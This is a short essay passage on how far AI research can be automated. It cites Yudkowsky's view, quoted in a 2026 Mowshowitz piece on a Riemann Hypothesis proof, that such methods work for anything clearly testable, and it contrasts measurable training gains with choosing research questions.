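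How far this matters for general intelligence depends largely on how much of AI research can be clearly tested. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Some of that work has a clear test, such as whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less computation, but there is no such test for choosing which question to study next, and the value of a choice may not become clear for years.
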